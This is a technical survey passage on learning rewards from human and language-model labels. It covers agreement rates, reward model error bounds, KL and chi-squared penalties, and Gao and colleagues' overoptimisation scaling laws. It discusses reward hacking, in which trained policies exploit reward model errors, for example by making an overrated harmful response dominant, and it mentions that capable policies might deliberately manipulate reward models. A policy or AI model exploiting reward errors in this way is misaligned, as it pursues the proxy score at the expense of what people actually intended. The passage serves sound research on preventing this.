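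In the other task, the agent turns the layers of a Rubik's cube to make an orange X on the front face. An agent trained on the true reward got stuck with three of the five squares correct, while one trained with ten comments completed the X. The true reward gives the complete X the highest score, so the failure came from the learning algorithm. The commenter could see that the agent was stuck and describe what to change. All ten comments also stated the goal, which a person can't do by choosing between two videos.

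A second cube task, the three stripes of the Italian flag, shows a disadvantage of comments. After five comments, the agent's reward levelled off at 6.67 out of a maximum of 7.88. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggest that the result already looked good enough to the person commenting.

The participants' task was also easier than conveying a preference of their own. They could see the answer, and every square was either right or wrong, so they didn't have to weigh competing aims as they would in the pandemic and traffic simulators. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also had to write a new prompt for each environment, so part of the labelling skill came from the researchers.

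### Does a fidelity score help people choose a reward?

Even if people find it hard to express what they want, a score might show them how well a proposed reward matches it. Two user studies tested this with TAC, the rank correlation between a person's ordering of trajectories and a reward's. The participants worked with handwritten rewards, so the results are about how useful the score is, not how good the rewards learned from language-model labels are.

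In the first study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of rewards for a small game in which the agent has to avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty. Participants could consult a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Without TAC, they picked the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with TAC, and to 95% when a chart of the two rankings was added. The paper reports a 41% improvement, which must be relative, since the difference is 28 to 30 percentage points.

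These differences remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also took about half as long with TAC, but that difference does not remain significant after correction, and the comparison excludes the time needed to rank the trajectories.

The "expert" was a program that ranked trajectories by how long the agent avoided hunger. The researchers used the same measure to grade the policies, so participants saw how well each reward agreed with the final test. The study shows that people have trouble seeing this agreement by reading a reward function, and that agreement on 12 trajectories can predict which reward trains better. It does not show how well TAC works when a real person, who may be inconsistent, ranks the trajectories.

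In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of videos from Lunar Lander, a simulator in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward to match that researcher's preferences. All of them saw the returns of the trajectories in 15 of the pairs, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC).

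Rewards tuned with TAC led to successful landings in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for those tuned without it. The standard error for the group without TAC was also 20 percentage points, which with five people is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the others' almost never did. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is encouraging, but different outcomes for a few participants could have changed it.

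Even with TAC, people adjusted the weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also trained rewards to maximise a smooth version of the score. The loss is

loss = 1 − average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the learned returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the function rises. Because tanh levels off, comparisons that the reward gets badly wrong have almost no influence on further training, which helps when some labels are mistakes or depend on something the features leave out. If α is 1 and the preferred trajectory is 5 points behind, the slope of this loss is 0.0002, compared with 0.99 for the usual cross-entropy loss.

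Rewards trained on the 148 comparisons led to successful landings in 70% of trials with this loss and 50% with cross-entropy, but the difference was not significant. The simulator's own reward led to successful landings in 100% of trials. The researchers also trained rewards on ratings from six or seven people for two other simulated robots. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, agents trained on these rewards earned an average return of 1,011, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the programmed reward. Each person's ratings had supplied about 5,700 comparisons. Some of the gap may exist because people wanted something slightly different from the programmed reward, but it shows that human labels don't guarantee a close match either.

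### How much agreement is possible?

Language models usually have no programmed reward to compare with, so researchers measure how often a labeller or reward model makes the same choices as people. The best possible score is below 100% because people are inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of responses and then judge them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

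To interpret such numbers, suppose that one response in each pair is better and that each person independently picks it 80% of the time. Two people then agree 68% of the time, by the same reasoning as for a language model's repeated answers. The table shows what else this implies for human and machine judges.

| Who is compared | Agreement if people are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 68% |
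| One person with the majority of three others | 74% |
| A perfect judge with one person | 80% |
| A perfect judge with the majority of three people | 90% |

A machine exactly as reliable as a person would agree with the human majority 74% of the time, while two people agree with each other 68% of the time. The first figure is higher only because taking a majority removes some individual mistakes. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that language models agreed with the human majority more often than people agreed with one another, and for the same reason it warns against taking this as evidence of better judgement.

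In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) compared language-model judges fairly with people by holding out one human rater at a time and measuring how well that person agreed with the median of the others. They did this for ratings of code summaries, code readability, and programmers' notes explaining a change. On all three, the best language-model judge from the original study scored below the held-out person. Replacing it with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

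The raters disagreed a lot. Six people rated how well programmers' notes described each change, and all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the notes. When nine people rated the readability of code, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

He et al. show that the way items are selected can also make language models seem to outperform people on the most disputed ones. If researchers select items because certain people disagreed about them, those people will agree poorly on the selection, and anyone who played no part in it will have an advantage. When a held-out person took the language model's place, that person showed the same apparent superiority on disputed code summaries.

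A model's scores can also correlate strongly with people's scores without matching them. In *EuroExec* (2026), DeepSeek v4-Pro's scores correlated more strongly with people's scores than people's scores did with each other. The paper attributes this to the model's more extreme scores, which were too high for the best answers and too low for the worst.

Agreement rates also depend on how ties are treated. According to *MindTailor* (2026), a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed with each other 63% of the time when they could declare a tie, and 81% when ties were excluded. A language model that agreed with people 75% of the time would therefore be above the human level if ties were included and below it if they were excluded.

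### How often AI labels match people's choices

The early results on AI feedback look good by these standards. On summaries, Lee and colleagues' best labeller agreed with people's choices 78% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another. If people agree with one another 75% of the time, then under the simple model they are right 85% of the time, and a perfect labeller would agree with them on 85% of pairs. Agreement of 78% would then mean that the labeller was right about 90% of the time.

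That estimate is probably too high, because human labels are likely to be more accurate than it assumes on the confident pairs that Lee and colleagues kept. If the human labels were 95% accurate, the labeller's accuracy would be only 81%. The estimate also assumes that people and language models make unrelated mistakes. If both favour long answers, they will agree on some pairs for the wrong reason.

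People's judgements of the trained models are a separate check on the learned rewards. Evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels in 50% of comparisons on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Neither result was significantly different from a tie. AI labels did better on harmlessness. Evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless when the model was trained on AI labels, compared with 76% when it was trained on human labels and 64% before reinforcement learning.

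The labeller did not need to be very accurate. Lee and colleagues also trained a summarisation model on labels from a language model of the same size. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, only three percentage points less than when the labeller was much larger. Fitting a reward model may have averaged out many of the small labeller's mistakes.

Some published figures measure agreement with another model's ratings rather than with people's. Mahan and colleagues describe their trained labellers as matching human preferences, but agreement with UltraFeedback's machine-made ratings shows only that one model can learn to imitate another. If those ratings have a bias that people don't share, imitating them more closely reduces agreement with people.

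Agreement with people varies widely between newer studies. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and three language models judged the same pairs of answers to doctors' questions. The rank correlation between the models' and the specialists' orderings of the AI tools averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. If there were no ties, the models ordered about 73%, 63% and 40% of the pairs of tools as the specialists did. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The models mostly agreed with the specialists on which tool was best but not on the order of the rest, which a reward model must also get right.

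Labels can be more trustworthy when several language models agree on them. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had three language models compare corrections of ungrammatical sentences and used only their unanimous verdicts as training labels. Where human annotators had reached a consensus, the unanimous verdicts matched it for 24 of 31 pairs (77.4%) and the split verdicts for 11 of 19 (57.9%). With so few pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain.

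However, combining more models does not replace human labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collects people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses. The majority vote of eight untrained model judges predicted these preferences less accurately than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human choices.

People can also guide a language model as it labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels produced this way matched a set of human-verified labels better than labels from either a language model alone or people alone. The gain was largest when the language model could look up similar examples that people had already checked.

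### From labels to reward models

A reward model can agree with people on examples like those in its training data but much less on others. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short stories from Reddit, where users post stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and labeled the one with clearly more votes as better. Because these labels came from people, any loss of agreement came from the reward model.

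The best trained reward models chose the more popular story in 78% of 2,480 new pairs, compared with 73% for the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training a judge to explain its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%, although reasoning often helps in mathematics and programming.

Fein and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. A group of 46 people compared the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst for each prompt, without knowing which was which. They preferred the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, even though the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart if the reward model has captured what readers like.

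One possible explanation is that the reward model learned from human-written stories and may not recognise quality in machine-written ones. Its accuracy was also close to chance on four of five other writing benchmarks, most of which use edited or machine-written text. The other is that the readers disagreed among themselves. Each Reddit label combines many people's votes, while the 56.4% is based on individual choices, which are noisier. The overall percentage doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

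*StoryAlign* (2026) found a related weakness in other existing reward models. They are much less accurate when people prefer a human-written story to a machine-written one than when both stories are machine-written. Training a policy on such a reward would do little to make it write more like a person. Average accuracy can hide this kind of weakness if most test pairs compare two machine-written responses.

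Accuracy also depends on the subject. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models with people's choices between chatbot responses, leaving out ties. The publicly available model predicted the response people preferred for 71% of mathematics questions and 57% of programming questions. The proprietary model did so for 88% and 74%. Accuracy may be lower for programming partly because a long program is harder to check than a short calculation, which makes people's choices less reliable.

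Robot reward models often reward activity that isn't progress. For *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) had people give partial credit to 250 attempts at household tasks. People gave one failed attempt at pouring 0.4 credit, but the reward rose to 0.77 because the cup was moving. In another task, the reward model rated cup stacking as half finished before the robot had touched any cups, apparently because some were already stacked. *Position* (2026) found that as tasks became more complex, three robot reward models came close to random guessing at reproducing people's rankings.

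Both papers attribute the problem to training data that consists mostly of successes. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues added examples of failure, with credits assigned mainly by people. Average success on three tasks after reinforcement learning rose from 40% to between 60% and 73%. Examples that were easier to collect, such as videos of a person deliberately failing the task by hand, were almost as useful as failures recorded on the robot.

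### When people want different things

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the assumption, used in the calculations so far, that each pair has a right answer and disagreement is error. Some answers express a stable preference, while others depend on how the question is framed or come from people who had no preference until they were asked. Even stable preferences can conflict because people have different values, and a majority vote then discards the minority's preference along with the noise.

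Current reward models have difficulty predicting individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict what a particular user wants. No reward model exceeded 76% accuracy in any subject area, and larger models were not reliably better. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on people's ratings of personalised answers had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with such ratings, similar to the stronger untrained judges. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately, perhaps because they were judging on behalf of someone else.

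When users disagree, more accurate labels cannot make a reward model match all of their preferences unless the model also has information about the user. Suppose that 60% of users want a short answer to a question and 40% want a long one. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can match at most 60% of their choices, even if every label correctly records what one user wanted.

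## Does a small error guarantee a good policy?

A reward model's test error is an average over examples that usually come from the policy before training. After training, the policy may often do things that were rare in those examples. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) work out when a small average error still guarantees a good policy.

### How small the error has to be

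Fluri and colleagues measure error as the average absolute difference between the learned and the true reward, divided by the true reward's range. They take the average over a data distribution, which assigns a probability to every state-action or prompt-response pair. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe, for an error ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. They assume that the policy is optimal under the reward model.

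They first prove that if the data distribution gives every pair a positive probability, then for any L above zero, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. An error on a pair with probability d adds d times its size to the average, so if the average is at most ε, the error on that pair is at most ε/d. A small enough ε therefore keeps the error on every pair too small to matter.

It is sufficient that

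ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · d_min · L

where d_min is the probability of the rarest pair. Fluri and colleagues show that this bound is tight up to a factor of √2. Returns can vary at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much as rewards, so the right-hand side is never more than 0.71 · d_min · L. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, evenly spread data gives each pair a probability of 1/128. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 then takes an average error below about 0.06% of the reward's range.

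The requirement is unworkable for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹⁴. No test set could show that the error is that small.

The second result fixes ε in advance. If some policy has a regret of at least L, and all the pairs it ever visits have a total probability below ε in the data, then the distribution is unsafe. This is because a reward model could match the true reward everywhere except on those pairs, where it assigns the maximum reward. The bad policy would then earn the maximum at every step, so it would be optimal under that model. The model's error is at most 1 on those pairs and zero elsewhere, so its average error is below ε.

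Sometimes no data distribution is safe. If at least 1/ε bad policies have no pairs in common, their probabilities in the data add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability of ε or less. For an error of 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can phrase a harmful answer in many styles, such as by replacing every space with a cat emoji. Even if labels cover some of these styles, others will remain rare in the data.

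EPIC's regret bound depends on coverage in a similar way. For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues give an exact safety test, a list of linear inequalities that the data distribution must satisfy. But computing the inequalities requires the true reward, so the test is usable only in toy examples.

These results concern the worst case, so a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than its worst case. He leaves open how many failures in practice have this cause.

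### An overrated response with a probability of 0.001

A KL penalty should keep a language model away from rare responses. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of both results for training with such a penalty. If every pair has a positive probability in the data, a low enough error guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the starting policy. This assumes that the starting policy is not already optimal under the true reward with the penalty. The guarantee is weaker than the earlier one, because a poor starting policy may be easy to beat.

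The negative result also holds with a penalty. For any fixed error ε and penalty, a distribution is unsafe if the pairs visited by some deterministic worst possible policy have a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C), where C is a constant that depends on the environment, the policy, L and the penalty. With the penalty, these pairs must therefore be rarer for the result to apply.

A separate theorem covers the usual set-up for language models, in which the labeller compares responses from the starting policy. It assumes that every response has a positive probability and that every prompt has at least one bad response that is sufficiently rare. A response is bad if its true reward is more than a fraction L of the way down from the best response's reward to the worst's. Under these assumptions, a reward model can predict the labeller's choices almost perfectly on the starting policy's responses,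 and the policy trained on it can still have a regret of at least L.

For example, suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that all ordinary responses to a prompt have a true reward of 0, which the reward model gets right. One harmful response has a true reward of −1, but the reward model gives it 1, an error equal to the full range of rewards. The starting policy gives this response with a probability of 0.001, so the average error is only 0.1% of the range. Only about 0.2% of pairs drawn from the starting policy contain both the harmful response and an ordinary one, so the mistake would barely lower pairwise accuracy.

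By the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the harmful response ends up with a probability of

0.001 · e^(1/β) / (0.999 + 0.001 · e^(1/β))

| Penalty coefficient β | Probability of the harmful response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | −0.001 |
| 1 | 0.3% | −0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | −0.007 |
| 0.2 | 13% | −0.13 |
| 0.1 | 96% | −0.96 |

The same reward model is harmless at β = 1 but disastrous at β = 0.1. The change is abrupt because the exponential must offset a factor of about 1,000, which happens when β falls to about 0.14.

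The score gap needed to make a harmful response likely grows slowly as the response becomes rarer. At β = 0.1, a response that starts at a probability of one in a thousand reaches 50% if the reward model scores it about 0.7 above the others. If it starts at one in a million, the required gap is about 1.4. An error of a given size on the rarer response adds a thousand times less to the average error, but the gap needed to reach 50% only doubles.

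### Why training may not get that far

The calculation assumes that training finds the best policy under the reward model, which can take a long time. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how the probabilities change along the way under policy gradient, the usual method for language models. They analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt. If each response has its own adjustable score, called a logit, then without a penalty the logit of response y changes at the rate

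π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

A rare response has little influence on training because the change is multiplied by the response's own probability. In the example, without a penalty, the harmful response would take about 75 times as long to reach a probability of 50% if it started at 0.1% as it would if it started at 10%.

Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on responses with a low enough starting probability, training on either gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. However, this probability threshold shrinks exponentially with training length, so the guarantee is of little use for long runs. Real language models also apply what they learn on one prompt to others. A style with a probability of 0.001 would appear about 300 times in 300,000 sampled responses, which gives training many chances to reinforce it.

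### Where a KL penalty fails and what might replace it

The example limits rewards to a fixed range. Without such a limit, even a strong KL penalty can fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for rewards with heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the learned reward under the starting policy exceeds any number t above 1 with probability 1/t². A new policy can raise the chance of a reward above one million from one in a trillion to five in a million. This adds at least 5 to the average learned reward, but the new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is below 0.0001. If those extreme rewards are all errors, the new policy is practically no better than the starting one.

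Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed with no upper limit, then the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. In two open reward models they tested, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores, but using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. This is good evidence against extreme errors in those two models. But independence is a strong assumption. The harmful response in the example violates it, because the error falls on the response with the lowest true reward.

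*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence. For policies π and π₀, it is the average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)² over responses from π₀. Moving most of the probability to a response that starts at 0.001 gives a chi-squared divergence of over 900, compared with a KL divergence of about 6. With a coefficient of 0.1, the harmful response in the example would have a final probability of 0.6% instead of 96%.

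This penalty limits the damage because the average error under the new policy can differ from that under the old one by at most

√(chi-squared divergence × mean squared error under the old policy)

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when training uses such a penalty. The better the learned and true rewards correlate under the starting policy, the weaker the penalty can be. For tasks with many steps, they apply the penalty to how often the policy visits each state and action, since small changes in individual actions can lead to very different states. In simulators for traffic, pandemics and insulin dosing, and in language-model training, penalising changes in these visit frequencies gave a higher true reward than penalising changes in the actions alone.

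The drawback is that the penalty treats all rare responses alike. If the response at 0.001 really were the best one, the chi-squared penalty would still hold it at 0.6%.

### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor one to train on. A correct ranking doesn't determine the size of the gaps between rewards. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward model can have no ranking errors and an arbitrarily large squared error, and that the reverse can also happen.

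Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad response with equal probability. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank them correctly. By the formula for the logits, the good response's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the first model and 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 under the second. Training is a hundred times slower under the second model because its scores for the policy's responses are nearly equal.

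The reward variance, which is the average squared difference between a response's reward and the policy's average reward, is 0.25 under the first model and 0.000025 under the second. When the variance is low, the training objective is nearly flat, because shifting probability from one likely response to another hardly changes the average reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient also cannot grow quickly once training begins. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times lower raises this minimum time tenfold. *MMR1* (2025) shows that, for a basic policy-gradient method, higher variance guarantees more expected progress per step.

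Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would remove the difference in the two-response example, but rescaling doesn't always work. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, so a small gradient may be mostly noise, and rescaling enlarges the noise too. Rescaling also doesn't help when a reward model gives very different rewards to unlikely responses but nearly equal rewards to likely ones.

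A reward model that ranks responses badly can train a policy faster than one that ranks them well. Suppose a reward model scores the best of 100 possible responses far above the rest but ranks the other 99 in reverse order. It correctly orders only the 99 pairs that include the best response, or 2% of all 4,950 pairs. Yet training on it moves the policy straight towards the best response.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, in place of the true reward and to supply the labels. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback data set. A sixth ranked responses in the same order as ArmoRM but with much smaller gaps between their rewards. The table shows each model's variance and accuracy after they put all the rewards on the same scale.

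| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% own responses | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% own responses | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% own responses | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% own responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

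Training on the model with the perfect ranking raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned rewards even worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could fall.

After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy on both kinds of response had the highest correlation, 0.94. These results come from only six reward models, and the researchers designed one of them to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the results do not show that accuracy is generally harmful. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the model with the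 highest variance produced the largest gain in learned reward but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models.

Shang and colleagues, from the same group, found that some reward errors speed up learning. Suppose that the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre response is much more likely at the start, training first moves almost all the probability to it and then stalls, because the other responses are now too rare to have much influence. If the reward model instead makes the large error of scoring the mediocre response −1, training moves probability directly to the best response.

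One variant of pairwise accuracy, designed to better predict training results, does not count a ranking mistake if the reward model scores the worse response below the policy's current average, since training will not favour that response anyway. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, this variant usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. No measure based on ranking alone seems to predict the outcome of training well.

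### Rewards that fail a new agent

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) found that a learned reward can depend on the agent that trained alongside it. In its experiments, an agent and a reward model learned together from comparisons of the agent's behaviour. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. They call it a relearning failure when the new agent does badly under the true reward. The labels came from the true reward with Bradley–Terry noise, so a biased labeller cannot explain the failures.

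On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, but the first agent's training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Training the first agent for longer improved it but made the new agent worse. With 8 million steps, most of the comparisons came from good runs. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned to distinguish between good runs but gave poor guidance to the new agent, whose early runs were unlike any in the data.

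A grid world with two rooms shows the problem more directly. An agent earns reward for staying in the inner room, so the first agent spent most of its time there and supplied few comparisons from the outer room. Some reward models gave squares in the outer room a higher reward than any in the inner one. The first agent still did well, but some new agents went to those squares and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models solved the problem in this environment, because their errors in the outer room differed and averaging reduced the falsely high rewards.

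The effect doesn't always occur. In a simpler grid world, longer training increased the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards but did not cause relearning failures. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later ran the same test on rewards that its method had corrected using feedback. New agents did nearly as well as possible in traffic, glucose and pandemic simulators. But on the glucose task, performance got worse when the new agent trained for many more steps than the method had used during correction.

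### Which behaviour to label

These results mean that the accuracy of a language model that supplies labels is only part of what matters. Suppose it labels 10,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy. A harmful style with a probability of one in a million per response has only a 2% chance of appearing among those 20,000 responses. If it doesn't appear, even a perfect labeller cannot correct the score the reward model gives it.

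Labels collected later in training can be far more useful. In the example of the overrated response, only 0.2 of every 100 pairs sampled from the starting policy compare the harmful response with an ordinary one, on average. Once the policy gives the harmful response 10% of the time, 18 of every 100 pairs do. A labeller that is right 80% of the time and makes random mistakes would label about 14 of these correctly and 4 incorrectly, which is enough to show which response is better.

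Collecting more labels from the starting policy doesn't solve the problem, even if they are all correct. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a reward model usually cannot represent the true reward exactly. The model that best fits the starting policy's responses will therefore generally differ from the one that best fits the later policy's responses, however many labels there are.

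Their remedy reuses the old labels, giving a labelled pair more weight if the current policy is more likely than the starting policy to write its two responses. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the trained policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 57% to 70%. Much of the gain may come from another part of the method, which measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy. In a separate experiment with a reward model as the judge, that change alone raised the win rate from 60% to 68%, and the full method reached 72%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Reweighting cannot supply information about unlabelled responses.

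Fresh labels can help, but labelling only the current policy's responses risks the kind of relearning failure seen in HalfCheetah, so some labels should still cover earlier and worse behaviour. Razin and colleagues replaced a quarter of the policy's own responses with UltraFeedback responses, which raised accuracy on UltraFeedback by 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the policy's own responses by less than one percentage point.

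*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes between errors that arise because users' prompts differ from those in the labelled data and errors that arise because the policy's answers differ. Labelling the new policy's answers to the old prompts addresses only the second kind.

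## What happens when a policy is trained on a reward model taught by another model?

A reward model's worst errors may be on responses that appear only late in training. To catch them, experimenters have to measure the true reward repeatedly as the policy changes, and asking people each time would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model to provide the true reward. Later experiments with language-model judges have copied this design.

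### A large model in place of people

The large model, called the reference, labels pairs of responses to train smaller reward models. While a policy trains on one of these reward models, the reference periodically scores the policy's responses, so the experimenter can track the true reward without influencing the training.

Gao and colleagues used a reference reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised policies against the trained models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With both methods, the learned reward kept rising while the reference score rose and then fell. This divergence is called overoptimisation.

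The curves have a simple shape. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the reference score is close to

score = d · (α − β · d)

and for reinforcement learning it is close to

score = d · (α − β · ln d)

The number α describes how much true reward the policy gains at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true reward from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, the true reward falls to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

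Larger reward models had a lower β, so the reference score peaked higher. More labels also helped, though reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many new comparisons raised the reference score substantially, but going over the same ones four times made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments did not produce an explicit law for the amount of data.

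In these experiments, adding a KL penalty did not change the reference score at any given distance from the starting policy, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors alone would not explain the fall. Suppose that the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Among responses whose learned reward is a certain amount above average, the expected true reward is above average by

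that amount × variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward and the other half is noise. Because this noise never makes the true reward fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

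Fresh labels should reduce this second kind of error. If the reward model is retrained k times at equal distances along the way, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β · d · ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

They also named two limitations of their experiment. The reference is not human intent, so the experiment cannot detect any mismatch between the two. Their policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves might not hold for more capable policies.

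### Judges that agree with the reference

Both warnings were relevant when Liu and colleagues repeated the design with gpt-oss-120b as the reference. Their judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 of the reference's ratings. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned in writing first, and most of these had learned to imitate the reference's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained three small language models on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

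Before this training, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning agreed with the reference almost equally well on 738 examples. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88 for the first and 0.89 for the second. The policies trained on them turned out very differently, although these scores would have given an engineer little reason to choose one judge over the other.

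| Judge | Agreement with reference | Policies' reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Overoptimised |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 0.897 | Overoptimised |
| 8B, reasoning not copied from reference | 0.860 | Overoptimised |
| 8B, reasoning copied from reference | 0.893 | High |
| 4B, reasoning copied from reference | 0.859 | High |

Policies trained on judges without reasoning overoptimised at every judge size, and most eventually got the top score of 9 from their judge. A larger judge delayed the drop in the reference score and raised its peak, much as in the 2022 experiments, and a KL penalty again failed to prevent the drop. Rubrics written by the reference for each prompt raised the judge's agreement with the reference but also failed to prevent the drop.

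The judges in the third and fifth rows of the table have almost the same agreement but led to opposite outcomes because they learned to reason differently. The 8-billion-parameter judge in the third row was rewarded only for giving the right score, while the smaller judge in the fifth had also seen the reasoning behind the reference's scores. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that copied the reference's reasoning, the reference score still declined, though less severely than without reasoning. Judges that copied shorter reasoning also produced weaker policies.

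The agreement test could not have revealed this, because its responses came from other language models rather than the policies in training. It measured how well the judges imitated the reference on ordinary text, which the policies no longer wrote by the end of training.

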